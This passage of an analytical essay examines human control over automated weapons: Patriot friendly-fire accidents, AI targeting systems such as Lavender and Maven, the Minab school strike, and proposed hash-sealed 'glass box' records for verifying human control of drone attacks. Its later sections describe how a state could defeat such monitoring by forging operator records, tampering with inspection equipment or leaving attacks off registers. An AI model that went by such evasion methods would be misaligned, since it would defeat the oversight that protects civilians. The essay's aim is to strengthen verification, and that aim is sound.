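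Defenders of automatic air defence reply that it stops attacks no human could stop. Hawley, one of Patriot's harshest critics, agrees that a salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm operators who tried to approve each shot. An operator who intervenes too much can also cause deaths. The Air Force's restriction effectively took Patriot out of the war, and Hawley thinks it was lucky that no more ballistic missiles came. In 1987 the captain of the frigate USS Stark held fire as an Iraqi jet approached, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. The United States then loosened its rules for opening fire in the Gulf, a year before the Vincennes fired on the airliner.

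The reply justifies an automatic mode against ballistic missiles, but not leaving that mode on when no attack is under way or letting it act on a single radar's report. The batteries that shot down the F/A-18 were in the mode that Hawley defends, and they fired at a missile that did not exist. A second radar, free of the interference, would probably have shown no missile.

### Why accidents do not give an error rate

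Hawley counted 11 Patriot engagements in the 2003 war, two of which hit friendly aircraft. That is 18%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 5% to 48%. This is the share of engagements that were wrong, so it excludes friendly aircraft that the crews tracked but did not fire on. If the crews had tracked 10,000 friendly flights (an invented number), they would have shot down 0.02% of them. Neither percentage shows whether semi-automatic mode would have done better, because it might also have let some real missiles through.

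The Gettysburg case has the same problem. Air Force Times reports that the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. Dividing the one friendly jet lost by that number does not give a friendly-fire rate, because the attacks are not a count of the Navy's shots or of the friendly aircraft that its crews could have hit.

Successful interventions rarely become public, because when a crew cancels an attack on an airliner, there is no wreckage and usually no inquiry. The good judgement of the captain of the Sides is known mainly because another ship fired. We can therefore learn from accidents how supervision fails, but not how often it fails or whether a more automated system would be safer overall.

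### Warning signs to look for

An assessor can still check whether a new weapon shares the weaknesses that contributed to these accidents.

| Warning sign | Where it occurred | What to ask the army for |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic mode is the default | Patriot in 2003 | The conditions for switching it on, and a log of every change |
| Identification depends on one source | Both Patriot cases | A second source, and an alarm when either one fails |
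| The crew is cut off from the wider air picture | Tornado, Malaysia Airlines 17, Ukraine International 752 | The rules for firing without a connection |
| The target profile is broader than the local threat | Tornado | Tests of the profile on friendly aircraft using their normal landing routes |
| Crews seldom override the machine or each other | Patriot, Gettysburg | Records of cancelled attacks, and the name of the person whose job is to object |
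| Nobody records near misses | Patriot after 1991 | Reports of close calls, and the changes that followed |

As with the vehicle detector, rare targets mean many false alarms, so a missing IFF reply is weak evidence of an enemy. In an invented example, 500 friendly flights pass a battery for every enemy missile, and 2% of those flights fail to reply. The battery will therefore meet ten friendly aircraft that don't reply for every missile. If 5% of those aircraft also fly like a missile, one friendly aircraft will meet both criteria for every two missiles that do, so a third of the targets the battery classifies as missiles will be friendly aircraft.

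Narrowing the profile so that only 1% of friendly aircraft fit it would reduce that share to about 9%. Keeping the broad profile but adding a second means of identification, which also fails 2% of the time, would reduce the share to about 1%. This works only if the two fail independently. If a power failure had disabled both of the Tornado's IFF modes, loading the missing codes would not have saved it.

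A low number of overrides is a warning sign only if the machine is known to make mistakes or the crew's training discourages doubting it, as Patriot training did.

Records of near misses could reveal these weaknesses before anyone dies. Hawley describes anecdotal reports of Patriot crews nearly hitting friendly aircraft in 1991, and similar incidents in later tests, none of which led the Army to change course before 2003. On the Gettysburg, according to TWZ, several sailors knew of frequent IFF faults, but the information did not properly reach their superiors. The Navy did not discover until after the shootdown that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. An army that reports no near misses after years of using such a weapon should have to show how it looked for them.

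## Check how humans approve machine-proposed targets

The crews in these accidents had to judge objects already in the air. Armies also use decision-support systems to propose buildings and people as targets for ordinary bombs and missiles, and the officers who approve those proposals often have hours or days to decide.

Human approval comes late in the targeting process. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how armed forces start with a pool of candidates and narrow it in stages until a few remain for approval. If software does the early narrowing, it largely determines which people or objects a human will consider. For example, if software reduces 100,000 people to a list of 500 and an officer picks 50 targets from that list, the officer has made real choices, but only after the software excluded 99.5% of the people.

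### From raw data to an approval

In this invented example, an army holds the phone records of 100,000 people in a city. Engineers give a program the records of 500 known fighters. It compares everyone's calls, contacts and movements with the fighters' and scores each person from 0 to 100. The command lists the 1,000 people who score at least 80. An officer approves or rejects each name, and a second program reports when an approved person's phone is at home.

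| Step | What can go wrong | What the reviewing officer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | The phone has a new owner | Who uses the phone, if there is recent evidence |
| Learning from examples | Some of the 500 "fighters" were police or aid workers | Nothing, because engineers chose the examples months earlier |
| Scoring | A taxi driver has the same contacts and routes as a fighter | The calls behind the score, if the screen shows them |
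| Setting the cut-off | A lower cut-off adds weaker matches | The score, but not how often people with that score are fighters |
| Approving | The officer trusts the list | Name, sex, address and anything else on the screen |
| Locating | The phone is at home with the family, and its owner is out | Live video, if a drone is overhead |

The cut-off matters most when a command wants more targets. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people on the list are not fighters. Lowering the cut-off to 70 adds another 1,000 people, of whom 400 are not fighters, so the share of non-fighters on the list rises from 10% to 25%. The officer's screen looks the same as before, with no explanation for the increase.

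### Lavender and the other Israeli systems

The best-known account of such a system in war is *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine. It describes software that marked suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including low-ranking ones, for possible air strikes. In the first weeks of the war in Gaza, the Israeli army relied almost completely on the software, which marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians and their homes.

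According to the passage that Longreads (2024) excerpts, officers had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking why the machine had chosen someone or examining the raw intelligence. One source said officers often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the target was male. Common Dreams quotes another source, "B.", who said a human had to verify a target "for just a few seconds". B.'s account suggests that officers had checked more at first.

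The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gives the reported error rate as 10%. At that rate, 3,700 of 37,000 marked people would be wrongly marked, though the army did not necessarily attack everyone it marked. Checking a target's sex would correct few of these errors. If a tenth of the wrongly marked people were women (an invented figure), the check would lower the share of wrong targets only from 10% to about 9%.

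The Israeli military disputes this account of the human role. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, it confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI but said the output is only advisory and humans make the key decisions. Both accounts could be accurate, because an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has formally made the decision. Logs of review times and rejections would settle much of the dispute.

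The evidence against the army comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who, according to the passage Progressive Hub reproduces, had served in the war and worked with the targeting software. They were in a position to know, and they were describing their own side's conduct. But six officers' experience may not represent every unit or the later months of the war. +972 and its sister publication Local Call also shared the accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024). Much of the other coverage repeats the same six officers' accounts, so it adds no independent confirmation.

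The Conversation, citing +972's reporting, describes two related systems. Habsora proposes buildings to bomb, and a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory". "Where's Daddy?" alerts the army when someone on Lavender's list returns home, often to their family. An officer who approves a name days before a strike can't know who will be in the house that evening, so someone has to reassess the expected harm to the family just before the strike.

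### What the software did in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). American planners used Maven, the targeting platform whose recognition rates were discussed earlier.

Maven combines satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports in one program. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that it can suggest targets, help staff rank them and recommend munitions, reducing hours or days of work to minutes. Anthropic's language model Claude scans and summarises documents within Maven.

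Reports differ on how far Claude went beyond that. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A Military Times article carried by Air Force Times describes Claude as ranking targets semi-autonomously and drafting legal justifications for the strikes. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers and does not directly create targets. A program that ranks sites already on a list could fit all three descriptions, depending on what the writer means by suggesting a target.

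Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, gave the official position that a human always decides "what to strike, what not to strike, and when to strike" (Harding (2026), in *AI at war in Iran*). None of the reports contradicts this, but they don't show how much checking came before the decision. That question became urgent after a strike on the first day of the war.

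### The school in Minab

The strike hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Estimates of the death toll range from 156 to 182, the higher figure coming from Iranian state media. Most of the dead were children.

The physical evidence is strong. The school building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images analysed by The New York Times show that a fence separated it from the base by 2016, that the watchtowers near it had been removed, and that it had three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt. A verified video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks.

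According to officials who spoke to the same newspaper in March, the American military's preliminary inquiry found that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplied the data, still labelled the building a military target. Investigators had considered whether AI was to blame, but officials said new technology was an unlikely cause.

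Later reports explain how the old label could have survived. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. In July, Cohen reported for CNN (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*) that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that some target intelligence was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the platform staff use to develop targets.

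These last claims come from unnamed sources, and the government has not confirmed them. The officer who led the inquiry submitted a report to Central Command in April, but by late November the Pentagon had not released the findings. President Trump first blamed Iran and later said old intelligence or an American mistake was possible. Cooper told Congress in May that the school stood on an "active IRGC cruise missile base" (Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026)). That description fits poorly with the fence and the public entrances.

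The public evidence therefore points to outdated data and a missing check, not to an algorithmic error. If the record was already wrong, software working correctly would still have ranked the school as a military site. An algorithm would have been at fault if it had classified a current image of the school as a barracks, but nobody has reported that.

AI could still have contributed in other ways. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's role unclear but describes the school as part of an AI-generated target list. Albergotti's sources, mainly former military officials, think the compound was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades. O'Connor mentions reports of "over-reliance on AI" without saying what people relied on it to do. Until the inquiry's findings are public, an assessor should treat the role of outdated data as well supported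 and AI's contribution as unproven.

### How the target rate limits the checking

The time available for each proposal is

time per proposal = number of reviewers × time each works ÷ number of proposals.

A command that sets the number of reviewers and the number of targets per day therefore also limits how much scrutiny each target can get. The table shows how long one reviewer would need, working without a break.

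| Proposals | 20 seconds each | 10 minutes each | 1 hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 minutes | 16 hours 40 minutes | 100 hours |
| 1,000 | 5 hours 33 minutes | 167 hours | 1,000 hours |
| 37,000 | 206 hours | 6,167 hours | 37,000 hours |

If the software makes 100 proposals an hour, a single reviewer has 36 seconds for each. Giving each proposal ten minutes takes 17 reviewers. With fewer, either unreviewed proposals pile up or each one gets less time.

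Longer reviews would have taken little staff time. Fifty officers working eight hours a day could have spent ten minutes on each of Lavender's 37,000 names in about 15 days. If the accounts of 20-second reviews are right, the army could have allowed more time for each name by assigning more staff or striking more slowly.

The same applies to the first day in Iran. Defense One argues that the school strike indicates that Maven lets targeting move faster than humans can validate the steps. That may be true of targets that turn up during the fighting, but the base in Minab was a fixed site that planners knew about long before the war. According to Albergotti, human reviewers would normally look over such targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Four reviewers at a time, working in shifts around the clock for 48 hours, could have given 1,000 targets more than eleven minutes each. The intelligence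 agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at each of the military's regional and other major commands.

A current image could have shown the reviewers the school's public entrances and sports field within minutes. If they saw only the old record of the school, a longer review would not have helped.

### What the duty to verify targets requires

The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on protecting war victims. It is also part of customary law, so it binds the United States and Israel, which have not joined the treaty.

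Sari divides the duty into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and identifying the particular person or object to attack. Sari writes about autonomous weapons, but the elements apply equally well to a human who approves a machine's proposal.

| Element | Gaza, according to +972's sources | Minab, according to the inquiry and unnamed officials |
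|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The software did most of it | Planners used old data, and the 2019 note never reached the target database |
| Assessing reliability | Officers did not have to examine the raw data | Commanders bypassed warnings about the data's age |
| Deciding legal status | Officers adopted the software's marking | The record labelled a school as a military target |
| Identifying the actual target | Officers checked that the target was male | The missile appears to have hit the building that planners had chosen |

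According to these accounts, the 20-second check covered a small part of one element. In Minab, the fourth element went as planned, and the missile's accuracy made the earlier failures deadlier.

Sari argues that the duty continues until someone or something has identified the actual target, so the user of an autonomous weapon cannot completely fulfil it at launch. This conflicts with the ICRC's view that the commander must be satisfied about every possible strike at the moment of activation. Decision-support systems largely avoid the problem because the reviewer knows which person or building the army intends to attack and can complete all four elements before anyone fires. A command that skips them gives up the main legal advantage of keeping a human in the process.

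The word "feasible" gives commanders some discretion, and the law does not demand certainty. In the first hours of a war, delay can let an enemy disperse or fire its missiles. This is a reasonable argument for checking less before striking a moving launcher. It is much weaker for a building that had stood in the same place for years, when a newer satellite image or an internet search could have exposed the mistake. Commanders also can't blame the enemy for a lack of time that results from the pace they chose for the attack.

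Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. According to Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, an attack that follows a failure to verify is a war crime only if it is wilfully directed at civilians or civilian objects, or is indiscriminate. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was behind strikes on the school and a sports facility, and that the strikes were war crimes (Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026)). A criminal conviction requires a higher standard of proof than "reasonable grounds".

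### Software that looks for reasons not to strike

The strike in Minab is also the best argument for using more software. Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this error, because it can compare old and new satellite images and search far more sources than an analyst can. The school appeared in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts want software to check every target automatically against public maps and pass any conflict to a human.

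Central Command has moved in this direction. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting from September, describes dozens of changes to Maven since the strike. The platform can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building has a civilian use.

An example with invented error rates shows why using software to flag possible civilian sites for review could work well. Suppose 20 of 13,000 proposed targets are really civilian sites. If the software flags 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it produces 18 correct warnings and 649 false ones. Reviewing all 667 for ten minutes each takes 111 hours, compared with 2,167 hours for the whole list. Each false alarm takes an analyst ten minutes to review, whereas a false alarm from a detector that chooses targets could kill people.

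How much protection this gives depends on what people do with the warnings. If Cohen's sources are right, the system warned commanders about old data before the war, and they went ahead. The upgraded Maven still can't correct the military's main intelligence database, so a mistake it flags can return in the next plan unless someone changes the record.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm and so don't get them. In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up these errors. Lewis thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine made the decision.

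Those checks seem to be scarce. Cooper testified that the school was the only civilian casualty incident he knew of in more than 13,600 strikes, but the Miami Herald reports that The New York Times had verified damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare facilities. The damage alone does not prove American error in each case, but Medill, a journalism school's news service, reports that Cooper said Central Command had not investigated any other allegations. Without such investigations, nobody can tell whether Maven has made strikes safer or more dangerous for civilians.

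### What to ask the army for

An assessor can learn more from logs of real decisions than from a policy that requires human approval. Four kinds of information matter most:

- Time per decision, as the full range of times and not only the average. Nine reviews of 20 seconds and one of 97 minutes average ten minutes.
- The rejection rate, together with an independent estimate of how many proposals were wrong, which puts an upper limit on the catch rate.
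- Access to raw data, meaning which images, calls and reports the reviewer could open, and how often they did. The logs should also show who overrode a warning and why.
- The age of the data, counted from the newest evidence of how the target is used, not from the last time someone approved the record. Kaine (2026), an American senator, wrote to the defense secretary that the school "continued to be revalidated" after the analyst raised concerns in 2019. The record could therefore have carried a recent approval date while the evidence behind it was years old. For a person, the equivalent date is the last time anyone confirmed who was using the phone.

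## Verify afterwards that a human was in control

The army under suspicion keeps the logs of its own decisions, so outsiders need a way to tell whether those logs are genuine and complete. A treaty requiring human control would raise the same problem for every country that joined. ICRAC members Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a solution in 2013, in the paper that also contains the exemption for missile defences. They would seal a record of each attack so that nobody could rewrite it later, rather than try to prove that a weapon is unable to attack alone.

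### Why inspecting weapons beforehand fails

*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) reports that about 40 countries have armed drones. A remotely piloted armed drone already carries cameras, a computer and a weapon that the computer can fire. Making it choose its own targets may take only new software or, as Gubrud and Altmann point out, the flip of a software switch, neither of which changes how the drone looks from outside.

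A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be much easier to check, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and attachment points under the wings. Altmann would prefer such a ban but thinks it is too late for one, because too many countries own armed drones and won't give them up.

Inspectors would therefore have to read the software, and states are unlikely to let them. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, explains that openness could show an enemy how to poison a system's data or interfere with its operation. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, adds that even well-documented code is hard to interpret and that a state can obscure it on purpose. Software produced by machine learning is even harder to interpret. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts it with nuclear weapons, for which trained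 experts can check physical measurements against objective standards. Methods for explaining what happens inside a neural network do not yet produce evidence that all AI experts would accept.

A successful inspection would not give lasting assurance either, because the state could load a different version of the software as soon as the inspectors left. Tamper-resistant hardware might make this harder. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses devices that would let owners of AI chips prove how they use them. The devices are meant for data centres, but engineers might be able to adapt them to drones. A state could still stop the verification at any moment and break its commitments. The arrangement might hold if both sides wanted it and each could respond in kind, which is more likely in peacetime than during a war.

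### How a hash seals a record

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a widely used one, always produces 64 characters. For the word "hello" the code begins 2cf24dba, and for "Hello" it begins 185f8db3. Changing one pixel in an hour of video alters the code just as completely. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly recover the file from its code or construct a different file with the same code.

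A state can therefore give inspectors the hash of a secret video today and the video itself next year. The inspectors run the same hash function on the video and compare the two hashes. If they match, the state has handed over the original file.

The hash hides a file only if outsiders can't guess its contents. Nobody could guess a whole video, but if a record contained only "truck, 14:32", an enemy could hash a few million likely phrases until one matched.

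### One attack from order to inspection

In this example, with invented times, a reusable drone fires a missile at a truck.

1. Before the attack, the operator and the commander each unlock the console with a personal key that carries an identity code. A recorder, the "black box", stores what the operator sees, a camera view of their hands on the controls, and every command.
2. At 14:32:20 the operator, who has already marked the truck, gives the order to fire.
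3. At 14:32:22 the drone fires. A "glass box" on the drone detects the launch and stores the time, together with a hash of the drone's own data.
4. At 14:32:25 another glass box, on the console, computes a hash of the operator's record, from just before the choice of target until just after the order. It stores this hash with the time of the order, 14:32:20. The pair is the use-of-force identifier.
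5. The console sends the identifier over the radio link, and the glass box on the drone stores a copy.
6. Some weeks later, inspectors from an international treaty organisation visit the base. They check that the glass boxes work and copy the identifiers and the drone's hashes. The records themselves stay with the army.
7. Months later, when the information no longer matters to the fighting, the organisation asks for the records of this attack. It computes their hashes and compares them with the ones it collected.

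The "glass box" is named for its open design. Anyone may study its hardware and software, so the state can check it for hidden surveillance and the inspectors can check that it reports accurately.

An enemy who stole the list of identifiers would learn how many attacks each console had ordered and when, because the time stamps are not hashed. Gubrud and Altmann write that a leak would reveal only "strings of gibberish", but that is true only of the hashes. The army could hash the times too, but then the organisation could not find the identifier for a particular suspicious attack.

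Inspectors would have to check that the clocks agree, as well as checking the boxes. If the drone's clock ran three seconds slow, it would record the launch at 14:32:19, a second before the order, and a lawful attack would look autonomous. If the clock ran three seconds fast, a shot that the drone fired by itself a second before the order would appear to come after it.

### Drones that do not come back

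Many drones destroy themselves and any box they carry when they hit a target. For these, Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station immediately before the attack. Equipment there would compute and store both hashes.

This weakens the evidence, because both halves now come from machines in the same place and under the same army's control. It also requires a radio link until shortly before impact. If a jammer cuts the link when the pilot locks on, the drone's last report dates from that moment. The record could still prove that a person chose the target if the treaty treated locking on as the order to attack. Altmann leaves this question open and says the rules for self-destructing weapons still need to be worked out.

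The number of drones also makes inspection difficult. Gubrud and Altmann want states to register every remotely operated weapon and let inspectors examine its glass box periodically. But *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) reports that Ukraine and Russia have both built and fielded more than a million drones. At ten minutes per drone, inspecting a million would take about 167,000 hours, a year's work for more than 80 inspectors. Inspectors would probably have to check the consoles instead, because there are far fewer of them. Altmann's estimate that the scheme would add only negligible cost is more convincing for large reusable drones than for cheap disposable ones.

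### What a match proves

If the hashes match, the army has not altered the record since the glass box stored its hash. If the console's time stamp is earlier than the drone's, the order came before the shot. The copy of the identifier on the drone proves that this drone and this console were in contact at about the time of the attack. The keys also identify the operator and the commander who were supposed to be in charge. But someone else could have borrowed a key, and Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave the command.

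The first of these conclusions depends on the army being unable to rewrite the glass box's contents before the inspectors copy them. Frequent collection leaves it less time to try. Altmann suggests that armies could also transfer the identifiers to a national server, from which the organisation would download them over a secure channel.

A match does not show that the operator was paying attention, since an operator who approves every proposal after two seconds also leaves a flawless record. Investigators can learn more from the record's contents, which include the time each decision took and any raw video the operator opened. Gubrud and Altmann would also require the commander to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and to hold fire otherwise. A recording of the screen can show whether that information was available, but not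 whether the commander understood it.

A match also doesn't prove that the original data were genuine. A program could choose the target, issue the "operator's" command itself and attach staged video of someone's hands, and the forged record would match its hash just as a true one would. The time stamp makes this harder, because the forgery has to be ready within seconds, before anyone knows which attacks will arouse suspicion. The scheme therefore works well against excuses that an army invents after a disaster, but less well against a state that planned to deceive from the start.

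Such a state would probably attack the glass box itself. Specialists in nuclear inspections have studied this problem in most detail. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, assume that the inspected country can defeat most seals, locks and passwords without leaving a trace, because it has a state's resources and is alone with the equipment between inspections. Hashing the equipment's main program is not enough, because the hash would not reveal a change to a setting that tells the program which other software to load.

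In one laboratory attack, altered software made a radiation detector count extra radiation during a known inspection period, so that a warhead with a tenth of its material missing would pass. The proposed defence is to run the equipment through a secret series of random settings before handing it over, then repeat the series when it comes back. Tampered equipment gives different results. This caught both kinds of tampering in the experiment. Inspectors could presumably test a glass box by feeding it random records, but the experiment did not cover such devices.

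### How many attacks to check

Inspectors could not study every record from a large war, but a random sample can reveal a lot. If r is the share of registered attacks that break the rule and n is the number of random checks, then

chance of finding at least one violation = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If 5% of registered attacks break the rule, 60 checks find at least one violation with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. This is the rule of three again, since 3 ÷ 60 = 5%. The total number of attacks hardly matters, so 60 checks work about as well for 10,000 attacks as for 2,000. Finding rarer violations takes far more checks.

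| Registered attacks that break the rule | Chance that 60 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 6% | about 3,000 |

In a war with 10,000 registered attacks, 1% is 100 attacks, and a sample of 60 would more likely than not miss them all.

The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every violation they check. If they recognise only half, the chance of catching a 5% violation rate with 60 checks falls to 78%. If fighting destroys a tenth of all records, about six of the 60 requests will produce nothing, and an army could claim that the records of its worst cases were among those lost. A treaty would need to require a second copy stored elsewhere, or count a missing record as a failed check.

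Unregistered attacks are the most serious gap. Suppose an army carries out 10,000 attacks and 500 of them break the rule. If it registers them all, 60 random checks will probably find at least one violation. If it leaves 450 of the 500 off the register, only about 0.5% of registered attacks break the rule, and the chance of finding one falls to 27%. If it leaves out all 500, sampling from the register can't find any.

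Nuclear inspectors had a similar experience. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes an early system that concentrated on the nuclear sites countries declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite the inspections. Under the stronger system that followed, inspectors can investigate suspected secret sites much more readily, often after a tip from an intelligence agency. Baker found no known major failures of this system.

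For drones, inspectors could start from the damage instead of the register. They could pick 60 strikes from wreckage, satellite images and hospital records, and ask the army for each strike's identifier. If 5% of strikes were unregistered, they would again have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But they would need to know who had launched each drone and roughly when. The sample would also contain too many strikes on cities, where investigators can work, and too few at the front.

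Altmann would let the organisation choose which attacks to check, either at random or in response to a suspicion. Signs of a violation include reactions too fast for a person and a swarm that splits into more groups than any plausible number of operators could control. Random checks are politically easier because they don't imply an accusation. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection when they suspect a violation, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that nobody has ever carried one out.

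### What wreckage and behaviour can prove

Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, also wants to check weapons after use, but with evidence that the army using them does not control. Armies that use many drones lose many of them, and investigators can take the remains apart. They may recover flight logs, images and video, trace the parts, and reconstruct how the software worked.

Behaviour in flight can also provide clues. Sensors might record that a drone reacted faster than a person could. Hundreds of drones moving together are unlikely to have a pilot each, although drones on pre-programmed satellite-navigation routes would look much the same. A group that changes its behaviour when something unexpected happens is better evidence of autonomy.

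Two of Kallenborn's hardware tests need qualifying. Kallenborn treats a drone's inability to receive commands as strong evidence of autonomy, but a drone that flies to fixed coordinates needs no receiver either. Kallenborn also treats the absence of a specialised AI chip as strong evidence that a drone could not attack autonomously. This may hold for drones that recognise targets by camera, but it doesn't hold for an older radar-seeking munition like the Harpy.

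The July attack in Zaporizhzhia is the best-documented case of this kind of forensic work. The original New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), adds that Ukrainian air-defence commanders first suspected autonomy because of the Nvidia computers and missing antennas. Investigators could then read the software, including code for recognising targets such as propane tanks, only because nobody had encrypted it, a mistake that is easy to correct.

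Sources outside Ukraine support some of the evidence. Nvidia confirmed from the newspaper's photographs that the computers in two other wrecks were its Jetson Orin model. Nvidia does not sell the model in Russia, but resellers offer it widely. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. That is a more cautious claim than saying a particular drone chose a particular target.

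Kramer also reports that the drone hit a wall on its way to the petrol station, so the point of impact doesn't show which object it had selected, if any. The code is evidence of what the drone could attack, but Kramer mentions no log of what it did in its last seconds. According to Meduza, Ukraine had found similar wreckage before this attack, with a camera and a computer but no antenna. This drone was therefore more likely designed without an antenna than missing one by accident.

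The two approaches have different weaknesses.

| | Sealed records | Wreckage and behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation from the army | Essential | Unnecessary |
| Attacks covered | Registered ones | Those that leave usable evidence |
| Value to an honest army | Can support its account of an attack | Seldom enough to clear it |
| Easiest way to defeat it | Leave the weapon off the register | Encrypt or destroy the computer |

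A register of weapons and sealed records of attacks would work better together. A wrecked drone that appears on no register would be evidence of a violation even if investigators could not read its code. An army accused over a drone it had registered could answer by producing the sealed record of the attack.

### Whether a ban is unverifiable

The best-known objection comes from *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter in the 2021 final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The commission called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable" and opposed a global ban partly because it saw no feasible way for states to prove to one another whether a weapon is autonomous. Foreign inspectors would need access to the weapon's code at short notice, and states would refuse because this would endanger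 the security of their systems.

Gubrud had answered this kind of objection seven years earlier by arguing that inspectors may be unable to verify what a weapon can do, but they could verify that an accountable person controlled each use of force. Altmann's 2024 article replies directly to the commission with the same argument. This reply answers the argument about code, because checking sealed records doesn't require anyone to open the software.

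The commission's own text also weakens its case. It lists detailed auditing of decisions by operators and their chains of command among the benefits of AI-enabled weapons. An army that can carry out such audits already has much of the material that ICRAC wants to seal. The commission also urged the United States to seek promises from Russia and China that only humans will authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It admitted that nobody could verify such promises but thought they could still be stabilising.

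NSCAI did not regard the problem as permanent. It recommended that the Pentagon and the Department of Energy develop technology to give other countries confidence in how a weapon works without revealing sensitive details. It also left open the possibility of regulating particular technologies once states could verify an agreement.

Its prediction that Russian or Chinese commitments would probably be empty is harder to answer. Gubrud thought that inquiries into suspicious attacks, together with inspections and intelligence, would make cheating too risky. That seems optimistic, because autonomy lets a drone strike despite jamming, and an army losing a war might accept the risk that inspectors will expose it a year later. By then the advantage may have decided the battle. Altmann calls political will the main problem, and recording devices don't solve it.

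### Arms treaties without inspectors

A treaty on autonomous weapons without inspectors would not be unusual. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, Alva Myrdal Centre, Uppsala University, 2026) covers 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021, nearly 40% of which had no oversight. A heading in the paper gives this as 40% of all regulated weapons, but the figure is a share of agreements, and one agreement can cover several kinds of weapon.

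The other agreements had one of three levels of oversight. At the lowest, members could raise concerns with one another. At the next, they reported on themselves, and at the highest, an independent body checked their reports. There were 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Wan and colleagues conclude that strong inspection regimes depend on both sides trusting each other when they feel highly vulnerable.

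States sometimes keep agreements that nobody checks. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on blinding lasers and expanding "dumdum" bullets, although neither ban has compliance measures. But states have notoriously violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which also has no formal verification. An unverified ban on autonomous weapons would probably be harder to uphold than the ban on blinding lasers, because armies have a stronger reason to want autonomous weapons.

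Independent groups can fill part of the gap. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions have no inspectorate, but a non-governmental monitor tracks compliance and has become their unofficial verification body. Gubrud and Altmann want a similar monitor for autonomous weapons. It could collect wreckage and witness accounts without waiting for the army concerned to consent, even if that army's government had never joined the treaty.

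### What exists so far

No public report seems to describe anyone building a glass box for a weapon or testing the complete scheme. Gubrud and Altmann called the scheme a "conceptual sketch" in 2013. In 2024, Altmann still listed development and testing as work to be done, first in simulations and then with real hardware and the cooperation of states. Altmann also wants researchers to study systematically how a state might cheat.

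Hash functions and secure time stamps are already standard software, and according to Altmann, armed forces routinely record their remotely controlled attacks. But the parts of the system that must work even if its owner is dishonest are untested. Nuclear specialists have more practical experience with this problem, including field demonstrations in 2020 and 2022, but Vavrek and colleagues still describe the authentication of inspection equipment as unsolved.

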